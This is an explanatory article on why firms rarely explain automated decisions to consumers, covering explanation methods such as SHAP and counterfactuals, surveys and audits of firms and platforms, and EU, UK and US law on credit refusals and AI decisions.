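# Why consumer products rarely explain AI decisions

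## What it means to explain an AI decision to a consumer

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for making an AI system's output understandable to people. The output that matters to a consumer is usually an automated decision, which is a decision about a person that software makes or that people base mainly on the software's output. Banks make such decisions about loans, insurers about premiums, and employers about who gets an interview. In a consumer-facing explanation, the firm explains one of these decisions to the customer or applicant it concerns, not to its own staff.

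Many of the field's worked examples involve lending. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her current account and applies for a loan, which the bank's automated system refuses. She may want to know why, and she may suspect a mistake, such as an outdated file or a mistyped figure. If she still needs the money, she will want to know what to change before she applies again.

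In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set three aims for explanations. An explanation should help a person understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it if it went against them, and show them what would bring a different result in future under the same model. They argued that a firm could meet all three aims without disclosing the inner workings of its software.

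### From score to refusal

The bank's decision starts with a scoring model, software that turns facts about an applicant, called inputs or features, into a number, such as an estimate of how likely she is to repay. In the systems that concern XAI, a machine learning program works out the scoring rules from the records of past borrowers. The lender sets a decision threshold and refuses applicants who score below it. If the threshold is 80, an applicant who scores 76 gets no loan.

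People can read some of these models. A decision tree is a short series of questions (is income over £50,000? are there unpaid debts?), and a clerk could trace a refusal through its branches by hand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial supervisors, calls such models interpretable. Other models are black boxes, which combine so many numbers in such complicated ways that nobody can follow a case from input to output. Even a small model can be a black box. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and it had 941 adjustable weights.

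Researchers have devised methods that probe black-box models from outside after they produce an output. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example, that income counts for more than age across all applicants. A local explanation covers one decision about one person, for example, that a woman's low balance counted against her most. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect developers, validators and regulators to care more about global explanations, and a customer who has received a credit decision to care more about local ones.

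Two common forms of local explanation are feature attribution and counterfactual explanation. Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, divides the credit among the inputs using a rule from game theory. With it, an insurer could tell a driver that driving history made up 40% of the influence on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and the location 20%. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000.

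Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* that feature attribution explains a score, whereas a counterfactual explains a decision. In their example, screening software rejects a job applicant who would have got an interview if the CV had also listed the programming language Python. The SHAP chart for the same rejection ranks other features above Python, even though changing those might not have got the applicant an interview.

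Recourse is a set of changes a person can make to get a better decision next time. The bank in the loan example offers recourse when it advises the woman to raise her balance to $14,000. Telling her that she would have gotten the loan at age 29 would also be a counterfactual, but it wouldn't be recourse because she can't change her age.

American lenders have long used reason codes, which are short standard phrases that each name a main factor behind a credit refusal or score, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits. The phrase leaves out how much the factor affected the result and what balance would have been low enough.

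### Why one answer does not settle three questions

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) separates two meanings of "why?" after a credit denial: why the system denied the person credit, and why that person is not creditworthy. The answers can differ because a model can predict default well from a proxy that does not cause it. An accurate explanation of the model will then name the proxy, which tells the applicant about the bank's software rather than her finances.

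A consumer who suspects a mistake needs different information. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use "contestability" to mean that a person has the information needed to demand that the firm revoke a past decision. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. In their example, a bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the ratio on file is wrong because of a clerical slip, a faulty formula or old data. If the bank tells her that she would have got the mortgage with a ratio below a certain figure, she can calculate her own ratio, see that it is already below that figure, and complain. But many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, and the bank's software could just as well have produced one about her savings, which would not have revealed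 the error. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

They go further and argue that nobody should expect a single counterfactual to serve both contestability and recourse. Recourse has to concern things the applicant can change, and most facts that make a refusal improper, such as race or sex, are not among them. This seems right for discrimination but is less clear for plain errors, since Aisha could dispute her debt ratio today and could also lower it over the next two years.

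The lender and the applicant also want different things, and this difference is harder to resolve. Advice on recourse assumes the refusal was correct and tells the applicant what to change, so a lender can give it willingly. An applicant who contests a decision believes the lender got it wrong, and the lender may prefer that she never finds the evidence. A bank that sends every refused applicant a tip about saving more has therefore answered the question that carries the least risk for the bank, which is how to get approved next time.

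### Explainable to whom?

Consumers are only one audience for explanations, and seldom the one that inventors of explanation methods had in mind. *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, distinguishes six groups in finance. Developers want to debug and tune the model. Risk managers want to know how it behaves under stress, and regulators want documents they can trace and measures of fairness. Internal auditors and traders have their own needs. Retail consumers want a short explanation, in words, that they can act on.

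Official definitions differ in the same way. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, defines explainability by how well bank personnel understand the system, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note. A bank could meet this definition without explaining any decision to a customer. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, refer instead to easily understood information for the people an outcome affects.

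An explanation that serves one of these readers can fail another because they need it for different purposes. A data scientist looking for a fault may find attribution values for a hundred features useful. Martens and colleagues consider the same list a bad explanation when a bank sends it to a refused applicant, who might have learned from one counterfactual that $200 more income would have been enough. They partly blame their own field, where researchers have built what interests researchers, a problem they describe with the borrowed phrase "inmates running the asylum".

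A counterfactual about income may be all that an applicant needs, but it gives a regulator almost no information about discrimination. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on. To find bias across a whole system, they recommend statistics over many decisions.

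In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) used an experiment with 8,860 adults to test whether more detail always helps consumers. Each participant saw five invented credit applications, each with an algorithm's decision, and had to accept or challenge each decision. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal the algorithm used wrong data, in another it relied on a single feature, and in the third it ignored an income of £280,000.

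Participants received one of four kinds of explanation at random. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and the average for past applicants, but did not explain how the algorithm used the data. Participants who saw this version judged 82% of the decisions correctly. Those told which features counted and in which direction did 3 to 4 percentage points worse, and those also shown the exact decision rule did 7 points worse.

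| | Plain list of data | Features that counted | Both combined | Both, plus the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% correct | −3 points | −4 points | −7 points |
| Refusal from wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal from reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

The added detail helped participants a little with wrong data, where they could compare two figures, but did harm when the logic was at fault. Belton and colleagues suggest that a reader who sees a rule checks whether the algorithm followed it and forgets to ask whether the rule is good. Of the participants given the plain list, 72% were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and the share was 4 to 6 points higher in the groups given more detail.

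Participants in the experiment judged strangers' applications, so they had no refusal of their own to be angry about. Every group received some explanation, so the results don't show whether any explanation is better than none. The more detailed versions also left out the data that the algorithm had ignored, which may account for part of the gap. This omission can't explain the effect of the decision rule, because two of the groups differed only in whether they saw the rule, and the group that saw it scored between 2 and 12 points lower on the wrongful refusals. Customers would tell a lender that they liked the longer explanation, but their answer would mislead the lender about how well it worked.

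### Four obstacles, proposed in 2023

Greene and colleagues asked why consumer-facing explanations were so rare when the research was plentiful and European law seemed to demand them. They named four obstacles:

- The choice of methods bewilders practitioners, who cannot tell whether to offer attribution scores or counterfactuals, or which qualities to look for in either.
- Law and theory give little guidance on what makes an explanation good.
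- Few consumers know that they have a right to an explanation, and fewer use it.
- Firms that make high-stakes decisions may prefer silence to an explanation that gives a customer reason to challenge the algorithm, or that reveals bias in the data.

Explaining an AI decision to a consumer raises several related worries. Explanations cost money to produce. They may reveal trade secrets or help people game the model by changing its inputs without changing what those inputs are meant to measure. A counterfactual explanation, which tells someone what would have led to a different decision, might also count as a promise. If a bank tells a woman with $4,000 in savings that it would have approved her with $14,000, but changes its model before she saves that much, it is unclear what the bank owes her.

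The list is a conjecture. It opens with "Perhaps", and Greene and colleagues measured none of the four obstacles, nor how rare explanations are. They cite a survey of data scientists to support the confusion over methods, but they cite nothing for the claim that few consumers know their rights. They mainly suspected another cause, that nobody had yet found a way to make explanations profitable, and they proposed advertising as a remedy. Still, each item on the list can be tested against evidence, and much has appeared since 2023.

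The sections below first cover how rare these explanations are, then take the obstacles in the order a firm would meet them, which differs from the order of the list. The firm's lawyers would first ask whether the law requires an explanation and what it must contain. Its data scientists would then choose a method, make sure that the result still holds when a customer acts on it, and find someone or something to put it into words. Managers would weigh what the explanation reveals and what it costs only once they had a draft, and they would learn whether customers ask for it only after launch.

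## How often consumers get an explanation today

Nobody appears to have measured how often consumers get explanations since Greene and colleagues called them rare. Doing so would require sampling automated decisions about consumers and checking what the firm told each person. Researchers and regulators have instead asked firms which explanation methods they use, and a few researchers have audited the explanations that large online platforms show.

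### Who reads the explanations inside firms

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which they believed was the first study of how organisations use explanation methods in working systems. About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use such methods yet. The interviewers asked the other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, which methods they had deployed and who read the results.

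Bhatt and colleagues summarise eight deployed systems that produce explanations, none of which sent one to a customer. In five, the explanations went to machine learning engineers, and in the other three to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. Engineers used local explanations to check a model before launch, for instance to see whether it relied on the features a person would use for the same task.

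In one case, an organisation that worked with lenders calculated Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, for individual decisions and converted them to percentages. Customer support staff could consult these when a borrower asked about a decision. Borrowers never saw them, although the organisation hoped to show them eventually. Bhatt and colleagues give a sample sentence that attributes 55% of a decision to the person's age, which few lenders would want to tell a borrower.

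An insurer in the study wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar drivers. It tried a method that finds the past customers whose records most influenced a prediction, but the calculation took too long for practical use. When the engineers let it finish, it mostly returned drivers whose highly unusual records influenced everyone's premium, instead of drivers who resembled the customer.

Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice. Its members probably explain more than the average firm does, which makes the absence of customers from the eight cases more significant. But only about half the organisations in that group were businesses, and the interviews date from 2019 or earlier. The study also used "end user" loosely, to mean either a person affected by a decision or anyone who acts on a model's output, such as a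 loan officer.

Some of the data scientists without explanation methods worked for companies that needed to explain decisions to customers. One company needed to give reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer complaints.

Later writing repeated the finding more often than it tested it. In *Pitfalls of Explainable ML*, Verma, Dickerson and colleagues (2021) drew on their experience at start-ups and public companies, but they cited Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that most organisations could not produce local explanations fast enough for end users. The two papers are therefore not separate evidence for that claim.

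Malizia and Paternò (2023) made a broader complaint in *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion piece in the computer science magazine Communications of the ACM. They could easily name papers that propose new methods but had more difficulty finding practical uses that had improved a business. They did not search systematically, and their main examples concern doctors who read medical scans. They also asserted that developers have no interest, at least for now, in explanations that cast doubt on their own systems, but offered no survey to support this. The piece seems to have drawn no published reply.

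A modest example of a good explanation for an ordinary user would be a firm telling her which factor, such as a late payment, had lowered her credit score. Americans already get something very close to that.

### What financial firms report

The best recent figures come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey financial firms about AI every few years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) drew replies from 118 firms, 75% of which used AI. Of the firms using AI, 81% (about 70 firms) had some explanation method. More than half used three or more. The most common methods were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%).

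The published figures do not show who reads the explanations. The survey describes feature importance as a global explanation, whereas SHAP can explain a decision about one person. Most of the firms that used AI therefore had a tool that could provide information for a letter to a customer.

The 81% counts firms that have explanation tools, and the share that uses them to write to customers could be far lower. A firm needed to explain only some of its AI to be counted, and the systems it explained may not have been ones that make decisions about customers. Many systems in the survey make no such decisions. The most common use was improving internal processes (41% of firms), followed by cybersecurity (37%) and fraud detection (33%). Retail banking accounted for 11% of all the AI systems that firms reported.

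Many firms also did not fully understand their own systems. Of those that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding and 34% a complete one. The main cause was software bought from outside suppliers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the regulators' next survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of AI systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated highly material, meaning those with the largest impact, the share rose from 35% to 53%. About a third of respondents said limited transparency into external systems constrained their use of them. A lender that cannot inspect its supplier's model will struggle to explain that model's decisions to an applicant.

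The 2026 survey drew replies from 196 firms, 86% of which used AI, though the regulators warned that the respondents and questions had changed too much for close comparison with earlier results. The 105 firms that completed the full version also answered questions about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. DIGIT reports that 16% of these firms used agents to communicate with customers and 34% either did so or planned to, but no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as approving customer outcomes.

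In a survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, 63% said they would consider less transparent AI if it performed better, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). The research company FT Longitude ran the survey in June and July 2026, and SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, sponsored it. Only 10% of the executives said their banks already let AI make autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale, but 76% expected this within five years. Executives who would consider less transparent AI may not adopt it, and a bank can send short reasons with a refusal even when its model is opaque. Still, nothing in the survey answers suggests that banks are preparing to explain more.

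Outside finance, the surveys are much smaller. Weitz, Dang and André (2022), in *Do We Need Explainable AI in Companies?*, questioned 50 employees of German companies and found that 62.5% had heard of XAI. Four-fifths had university degrees and hardly any were ordinary workers, so the figure probably overstates awareness in German companies. It also measures whether people know the term, not whether their employers explain anything to customers.

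### What consumers receive

Some explanations of automated decisions reach very large numbers of consumers. Explanations differ in how much they disclose about the individual case.

| What the consumer receives | What it discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US credit refusal notice | The main reasons for the refusal, usually no more than four | How much each reason counted, and what would have been enough |
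| Factors listed with a US credit score | The score and the few factors that lowered it most | The points lost to each factor, and the lender's own rules |
| Credit score simulator | An estimated score after a change the user chooses, such as paying off a card | Whether a lender would then approve the loan |
| "Why am I seeing this ad?" panel | Some of the advertiser's targeting choices, such as age range or an interest | Most of what led the platform's software to pick this user |
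| Recommender disclosure | The factors that generally shape a feed, and on some apps a short reason for one item | How much each factor counted for that item |
| Statement of reasons under the EU's Digital Services Act | The restriction, the rule the user broke, and whether software played a part | How the software came to classify the post as it did |

Refusal notices from American lenders are the clearest exception to the claim that explanations are rare. The law requires lenders to give each refused applicant specific reasons for the decision. But these are usually reason codes, and a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. An applicant told that her debts are too high for her income doesn't learn which figures the lender used. If one of them is wrong, as in Huang and Grote's example of Aisha's mortgage, she knows where to start looking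 but has no figure to compare with her own.

Credit reports fill part of this gap. An American who sees a late payment among the factors that lowered her score can order her report, find the entry and dispute it if she paid on time. A credit report resembles the plain list of data that worked best in Belton and colleagues' experiment, though without the averages for past applicants. It covers only the credit bureau's data, so it leaves out her income and whatever else the lender fed into its own model.

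A credit score simulator is the closest thing to a counterfactual explanation that many consumers can use, but the user must guess which change to try. The simulator also estimates a general credit score, while the lender may use a different score or combine it with facts the simulator doesn't include.

American mortgage lending is a rare case in which the reasons for refusals are counted. Most mortgage lenders report why they refused each application to the federal government, choosing from a short standard list that includes debt-to-income ratio, credit history and collateral. The public data show how often lenders pick each reason, but not whether that reason determined the decision. No published audit appears to have compared a sample of refusal notices with the models behind them, so outsiders largely don't know how accurately these notices, the most widespread consumer explanation in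 lending, describe what the models did.

### Audits of the platforms

Anyone can buy an advertisement, which makes it easier for researchers to audit the panels that explain why a user sees one. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues aimed Facebook advertisements at volunteers and compared the characteristics they had targeted with those the panel showed. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When an advertiser had targeted several characteristics, the panel tended to show the most common one, which is also the least informative. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive characteristic by also targeting a common one. Facebook has since added detail to the panel, so the findings describe an older version. They still show that a true statement about one factor can mislead a reader who takes it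 for the whole reason.

TikTok offers users a short list of reasons why it showed them a particular video. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested these reasons using automated accounts whose behaviour they controlled. They found that many of the reasons were generic and some were inaccurate.

News organisations have their own recommenders, and even a public commitment to transparency doesn't determine which explanations readers see. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of people who build news recommenders, describes earlier research in which Cools interviewed 22 people at the BBC, most of them in technical roles. The BBC's policies and AI principles called for transparency and explainability, but its teams interpreted and applied these terms differently.

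The largest collection of individual reasons comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. When a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account, it generally has to send the user a statement of reasons, and all but the smallest online platforms also file a copy in a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first hundred days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X (formerly Twitter).

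Those 353 million records show that it isn't rare for firms to give individual reasons. However, a user who reads that her post broke the rule on hate speech, and that software detected it, still doesn't know which words or which part of the picture caused the trouble. She can appeal, but she has to guess what to argue against. The statements also cover only moderation, so they don't help people who want to know why a platform charged them a certain price or ranked them below someone else.

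### Jobs, homes, insurance and bank accounts

There is less evidence about other areas of consumers' lives, and some of it concerns a weaker form of disclosure. New York City requires employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to notify them and publish a bias audit of the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. A missing notice does not prove a violation, because employers have much discretion over whether the law covers their tools, and some of the 391 may not use such tools at all. Even candidates who see a notice learn from it only that software takes part in the screening, not why it rejected them.

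Tenants may receive a score without an explanation of it. In December 2024 The Guardian reported the case of Mary Louis, who applied for a flat in Massachusetts and received a score of 324 from SafeRent, a tenant-screening service. The eleven-page report recommended that the landlord decline her, but it did not explain how the software had calculated the score or weighed the factors. The case shows that a long report can contain a great deal of data about a person without explaining the decision, though one case cannot show how other screening companies behave.

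Nobody seems to have counted how many insurance customers learn what raised their premiums. Even a firm that wants to tell its customers can fail, as the insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' study did. Explanations for closed bank accounts are even harder to study. When a bank's software flags a customer for possible money laundering, the bank often says as little as it can, because warning a suspect may itself be an offence. Innocent customers are therefore told as little as guilty ones, and outsiders cannot tell from what the bank says how large a part the software played.

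### What is rare

On this evidence, short standard reasons are common. American lenders routinely send them with refusals, and platforms in the EU issue millions of them. "Rare" better describes explanations of which facts about a person the system used and how they affected the result, in enough detail for the person to check. None of the common notices does this fully, though the American combination of a refusal notice and a credit report comes closest.

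Even this narrower claim rests on interviews, a few audits and the contents of standard notices. British figures for 2024 show that most financial firms using AI have explanation methods, but the figures don't measure how many refused customers benefit from them. A regulator could find out without new technology by sampling refusals from several lenders and comparing the letters with the records of what the models did.

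## When the law requires an explanation

Neither the EU, Britain nor the United States gives consumers a general right to an explanation of AI decisions. Instead, there are several separate rules, each of which applies under different conditions. Whether a lender must explain a refused loan can depend on where the applicant lives, whether the loan is a mortgage, whether a clerk looked at the file, and which company calculated the score.

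### Did software decide alone?

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask the firm for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the firm normally has a month to answer. Articles 13 and 14 also require the firm to provide such information without being asked, around the time it obtains the person's data.

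For years lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, mentions such a right, but recitals are not binding. Article 22 does not list explanation among its minimum safeguards, which are the rights to reach a human, to give one's view and to contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, largely ended the dispute in February 2025, when it interpreted Article 15(1)(h) as including a duty to explain individual decisions in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

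*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for Article 22. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effects must be legal or similarly significant. A loan refusal easily meets the first and third conditions, since recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The second condition exempts many firms. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of financial firms, 55% of AI systems involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% made decisions fully autonomously. The figures are British, and many of the systems had nothing to do with customers, but they suggest that a rule covering only decisions that software makes alone would exclude much automated decision-making.

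A firm may also try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each refusal. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". A March 2025 draft from the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was more detailed. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, it called for reviewers who have real authority to overrule the software and use that authority when a case warrants it.

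An applicant can't easily check any of this. A refusal letter with a clerk's name on it looks the same whether the clerk spent twenty minutes on the file or two seconds. If the bank tells her a person made the decision, she has to persuade a regulator or a court to investigate what that person did.

### When a credit bureau calculates the score

Many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau, which makes it less obvious who made the decision. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual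 decisions.

The German court that heard her case noticed a gap in this arrangement. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA owed her no information about the logic behind the score, and the lender couldn't provide it because SCHUFA had never shared it. Yet the score normally determined whether a lender would deal with her and on what terms.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The credit bureau then has to explain the score. The same reasoning could apply to insurance policies, car leases and buy-now-pay-later arrangements, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. This reasoning has already affected firms outside banking. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks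 before visiting customers' homes, PPC Land reports.

How strongly a lender has to draw on the score is still unsettled. A lender that refuses everyone below a certain SCHUFA score clearly draws on it strongly enough. But if a lender combines the score with income, savings and payment history in its own model, the bureau could again argue that it had decided nothing. The bureau's explanation would also be incomplete, because it may know why an applicant scored 76 but not that the lender requires 80.

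Consumers still had to wait for an explanation after the ruling. The CJEU sent the case back to Germany, where the court had to consider whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring. OQ had complained to her regulator in October 2018, and it was November 2025 before a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

### The new rule for consumer loans

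Since 20 November 2026, a newer EU law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, has applied even when software does not decide alone. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment of a consumer that involves automated processing, according to a European Parliament summary. The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes the right to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, according to the text on Lawplayer.

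Having a clerk act on the score no longer exempts a bank from explaining why it refused a consumer loan. The lender must also give the explanation when another company calculated the score. A lender that relies on a credit bureau or a software supplier will therefore need enough information from it to answer the applicant. British financial firms already commonly complain that they have limited insight into their suppliers' systems.

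The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many buy-now-pay-later loans, but it excludes mortgages. A mortgage applicant such as Aisha, in Huang and Grote's example, would still have to rely on the GDPR or the AI Act for an explanation. The EU's mortgage directive requires the lender to tell her that it based the refusal on automated processing, but not to explain how the software reached its result.

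The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025. The Netherlands was late. Its implementing decree was still a draft in April 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave its opinion in *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026). In Germany, according to slides by Muller, the draft bill included the directive's duties on creditworthiness but did not specify the obligation to explain credit decisions.

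Such delays matter because a consumer generally can't enforce a directive against a private company before her country has turned it into national law. Until then, a bank can ignore an applicant who cites Article 18(8).

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, extends the right to explanation to some decisions outside lending. Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, to explain a decision it based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have affected her significantly, and she must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to explain applies even if a human used that output to make the final decision.

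Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which include software for credit scoring, recruitment, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Car insurance is not on the list, and the entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for consumer loans, the GDPR and the credit directive will mostly apply instead. Article 86 would help more when a manager rejects a job applicant because of a low score from screening software.

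Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, although legislators postponed other parts of the Act a few days before then. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that these sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties of the companies that make or use them. Article 86 kept its original date because it is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus amended Articles 77 and 95 but nothing between them.

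It is less clear whether the right covers anyone yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. A rejected job applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already public.

Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for her. As amended, it exempts operators of high-risk systems from everything in the Act except the prohibitions, provided the systems were on the market or in service before Chapter III applies and their design doesn't change significantly afterward. Read literally, it exempts every recruitment tool and scoring model now in use from Article 86, probably until at least December 2027. But the introductory passage on this exemption is about product obligations and certification, not the rights of people affected by a decision. A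 court might therefore read the exemption more narrowly, though none seems to have ruled on it yet.

If Article 86 already binds an employer, the employer must explain its decision to a rejected candidate who asks, even though the Act doesn't require its software supplier to provide the necessary documentation until December 2027. The employer also doesn't have to tell candidates before then that it uses a high-risk system, so few will know to ask. If the exemption applies, Article 86 won't bind the employer before December 2027, and will bind it afterwards only if someone significantly changes the software's design. A cautious employer would still write a right to the documentation into its next contract with the supplier, since a redesign could end the exemption.

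The penalty for ignoring Article 86 is also uncertain. The article isn't on the Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so member states have to set their own penalties. The EU's AI Office can impose fines that large for breaches of any provision, but only for the systems it supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms. The law firm Cooley notes that national authorities remain in charge of banks and insurers. When Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable after the Omnibus, several member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

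### Looser rules on automation

The European Commission also wants to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. It published this proposal in November 2025, on the same day as the separate AI Omnibus. The change would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. A firm could let software alone make a decision even where a human could have made it. PPC Land still described the change as a proposal in August 2026.

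The new freedom to automate decisions could increase the number of explanations firms owe, because the GDPR requires an explanation when software decides alone. A bank that dropped its human reviewers would take on a duty it had previously avoided, unless legislators also weakened that duty.

Britain has already loosened its version of the regulation, the UK GDPR. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. As Rijo describes, firms may now let software alone make significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards include giving the person information about the decision and letting them contest it.

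These articles still apply only where there was no meaningful human involvement, so a British lender with a genuine human reviewer has no obligations under them. The EU's new credit directive does not apply in Britain either, so if a clerk refuses a loan partly because of a score, an applicant there has a weaker claim to an explanation than one in an EU country that has adopted the directive.

### In the United States, the refusal is the trigger

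The main American rule comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending. Since 1977, under an amendment to the act and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application has had to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender generally has 30 days to notify her. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network made the decision, so an American lender's lawyers don't need to work out how much a human contributed.

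The rule also applies when a lender closes an account or worsens its terms, with some exceptions. It doesn't cover the price of a new loan that the borrower accepts, so someone who takes a loan at a higher interest rate than she hoped for has no right under this Act to know why.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act fills part of this gap. A lender, insurer, landlord or employer that turns someone down because of a credit report has to tell that person and name the bureau that supplied the report. If it used a credit score, it also has to disclose the score and the main factors behind it. An insurer that charges more because of a report has similar duties, and a lender that offers worse terms because of one generally has to tell the borrower or show them the score.

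The refusal notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. This resembles the answer OQ got from SCHUFA, but it does less harm in the United States because lenders usually receive reason codes with credit scores. A lender can then give reasons in the notice even if it doesn't understand the bureau's model.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, issued a circular stating that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex to explain. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if the true reason was not listed. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

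The withdrawal left the statute and Regulation B in place, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. A circular only states the agency's interpretation of the law, and a court can reach the same interpretation without it. But a lender with an opaque model now has less reason to expect action from the federal regulator, and an applicant who sues has lost an official statement to cite. Nobody seems to have measured whether refusal notices became less specific afterwards.

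State rules will soon add to the federal ones. According to Rijo, California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. They let consumers ask how a business used such technology in a significant decision, for example about a loan, a home or a job. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so having a human reviewer can exempt a decision, much as in Europe. The privacy law behind the rules also exempts much of the data already covered by federal laws on financial privacy and credit reports, so many loan refusals may fall outside the rules. Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, also applies from January 2027.

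### Prices, feeds and advertisements

Many everyday AI decisions fall outside these laws because their effect on any one person is too small. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to most advertising, as Rijo notes. It could apply to automated pricing, but only where the price seriously affects the person.

Other laws require firms to disclose something about these systems, but usually much less than an explanation of an individual decision. In the EU, online traders must tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price, but they don't have to explain how they arrived at the price. New York State has a similar rule. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main factors that shape their recommendations, which in XAI is called a global explanation. The Act requires reasons for an individual decision only when a platform restricts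 a user's post or account.

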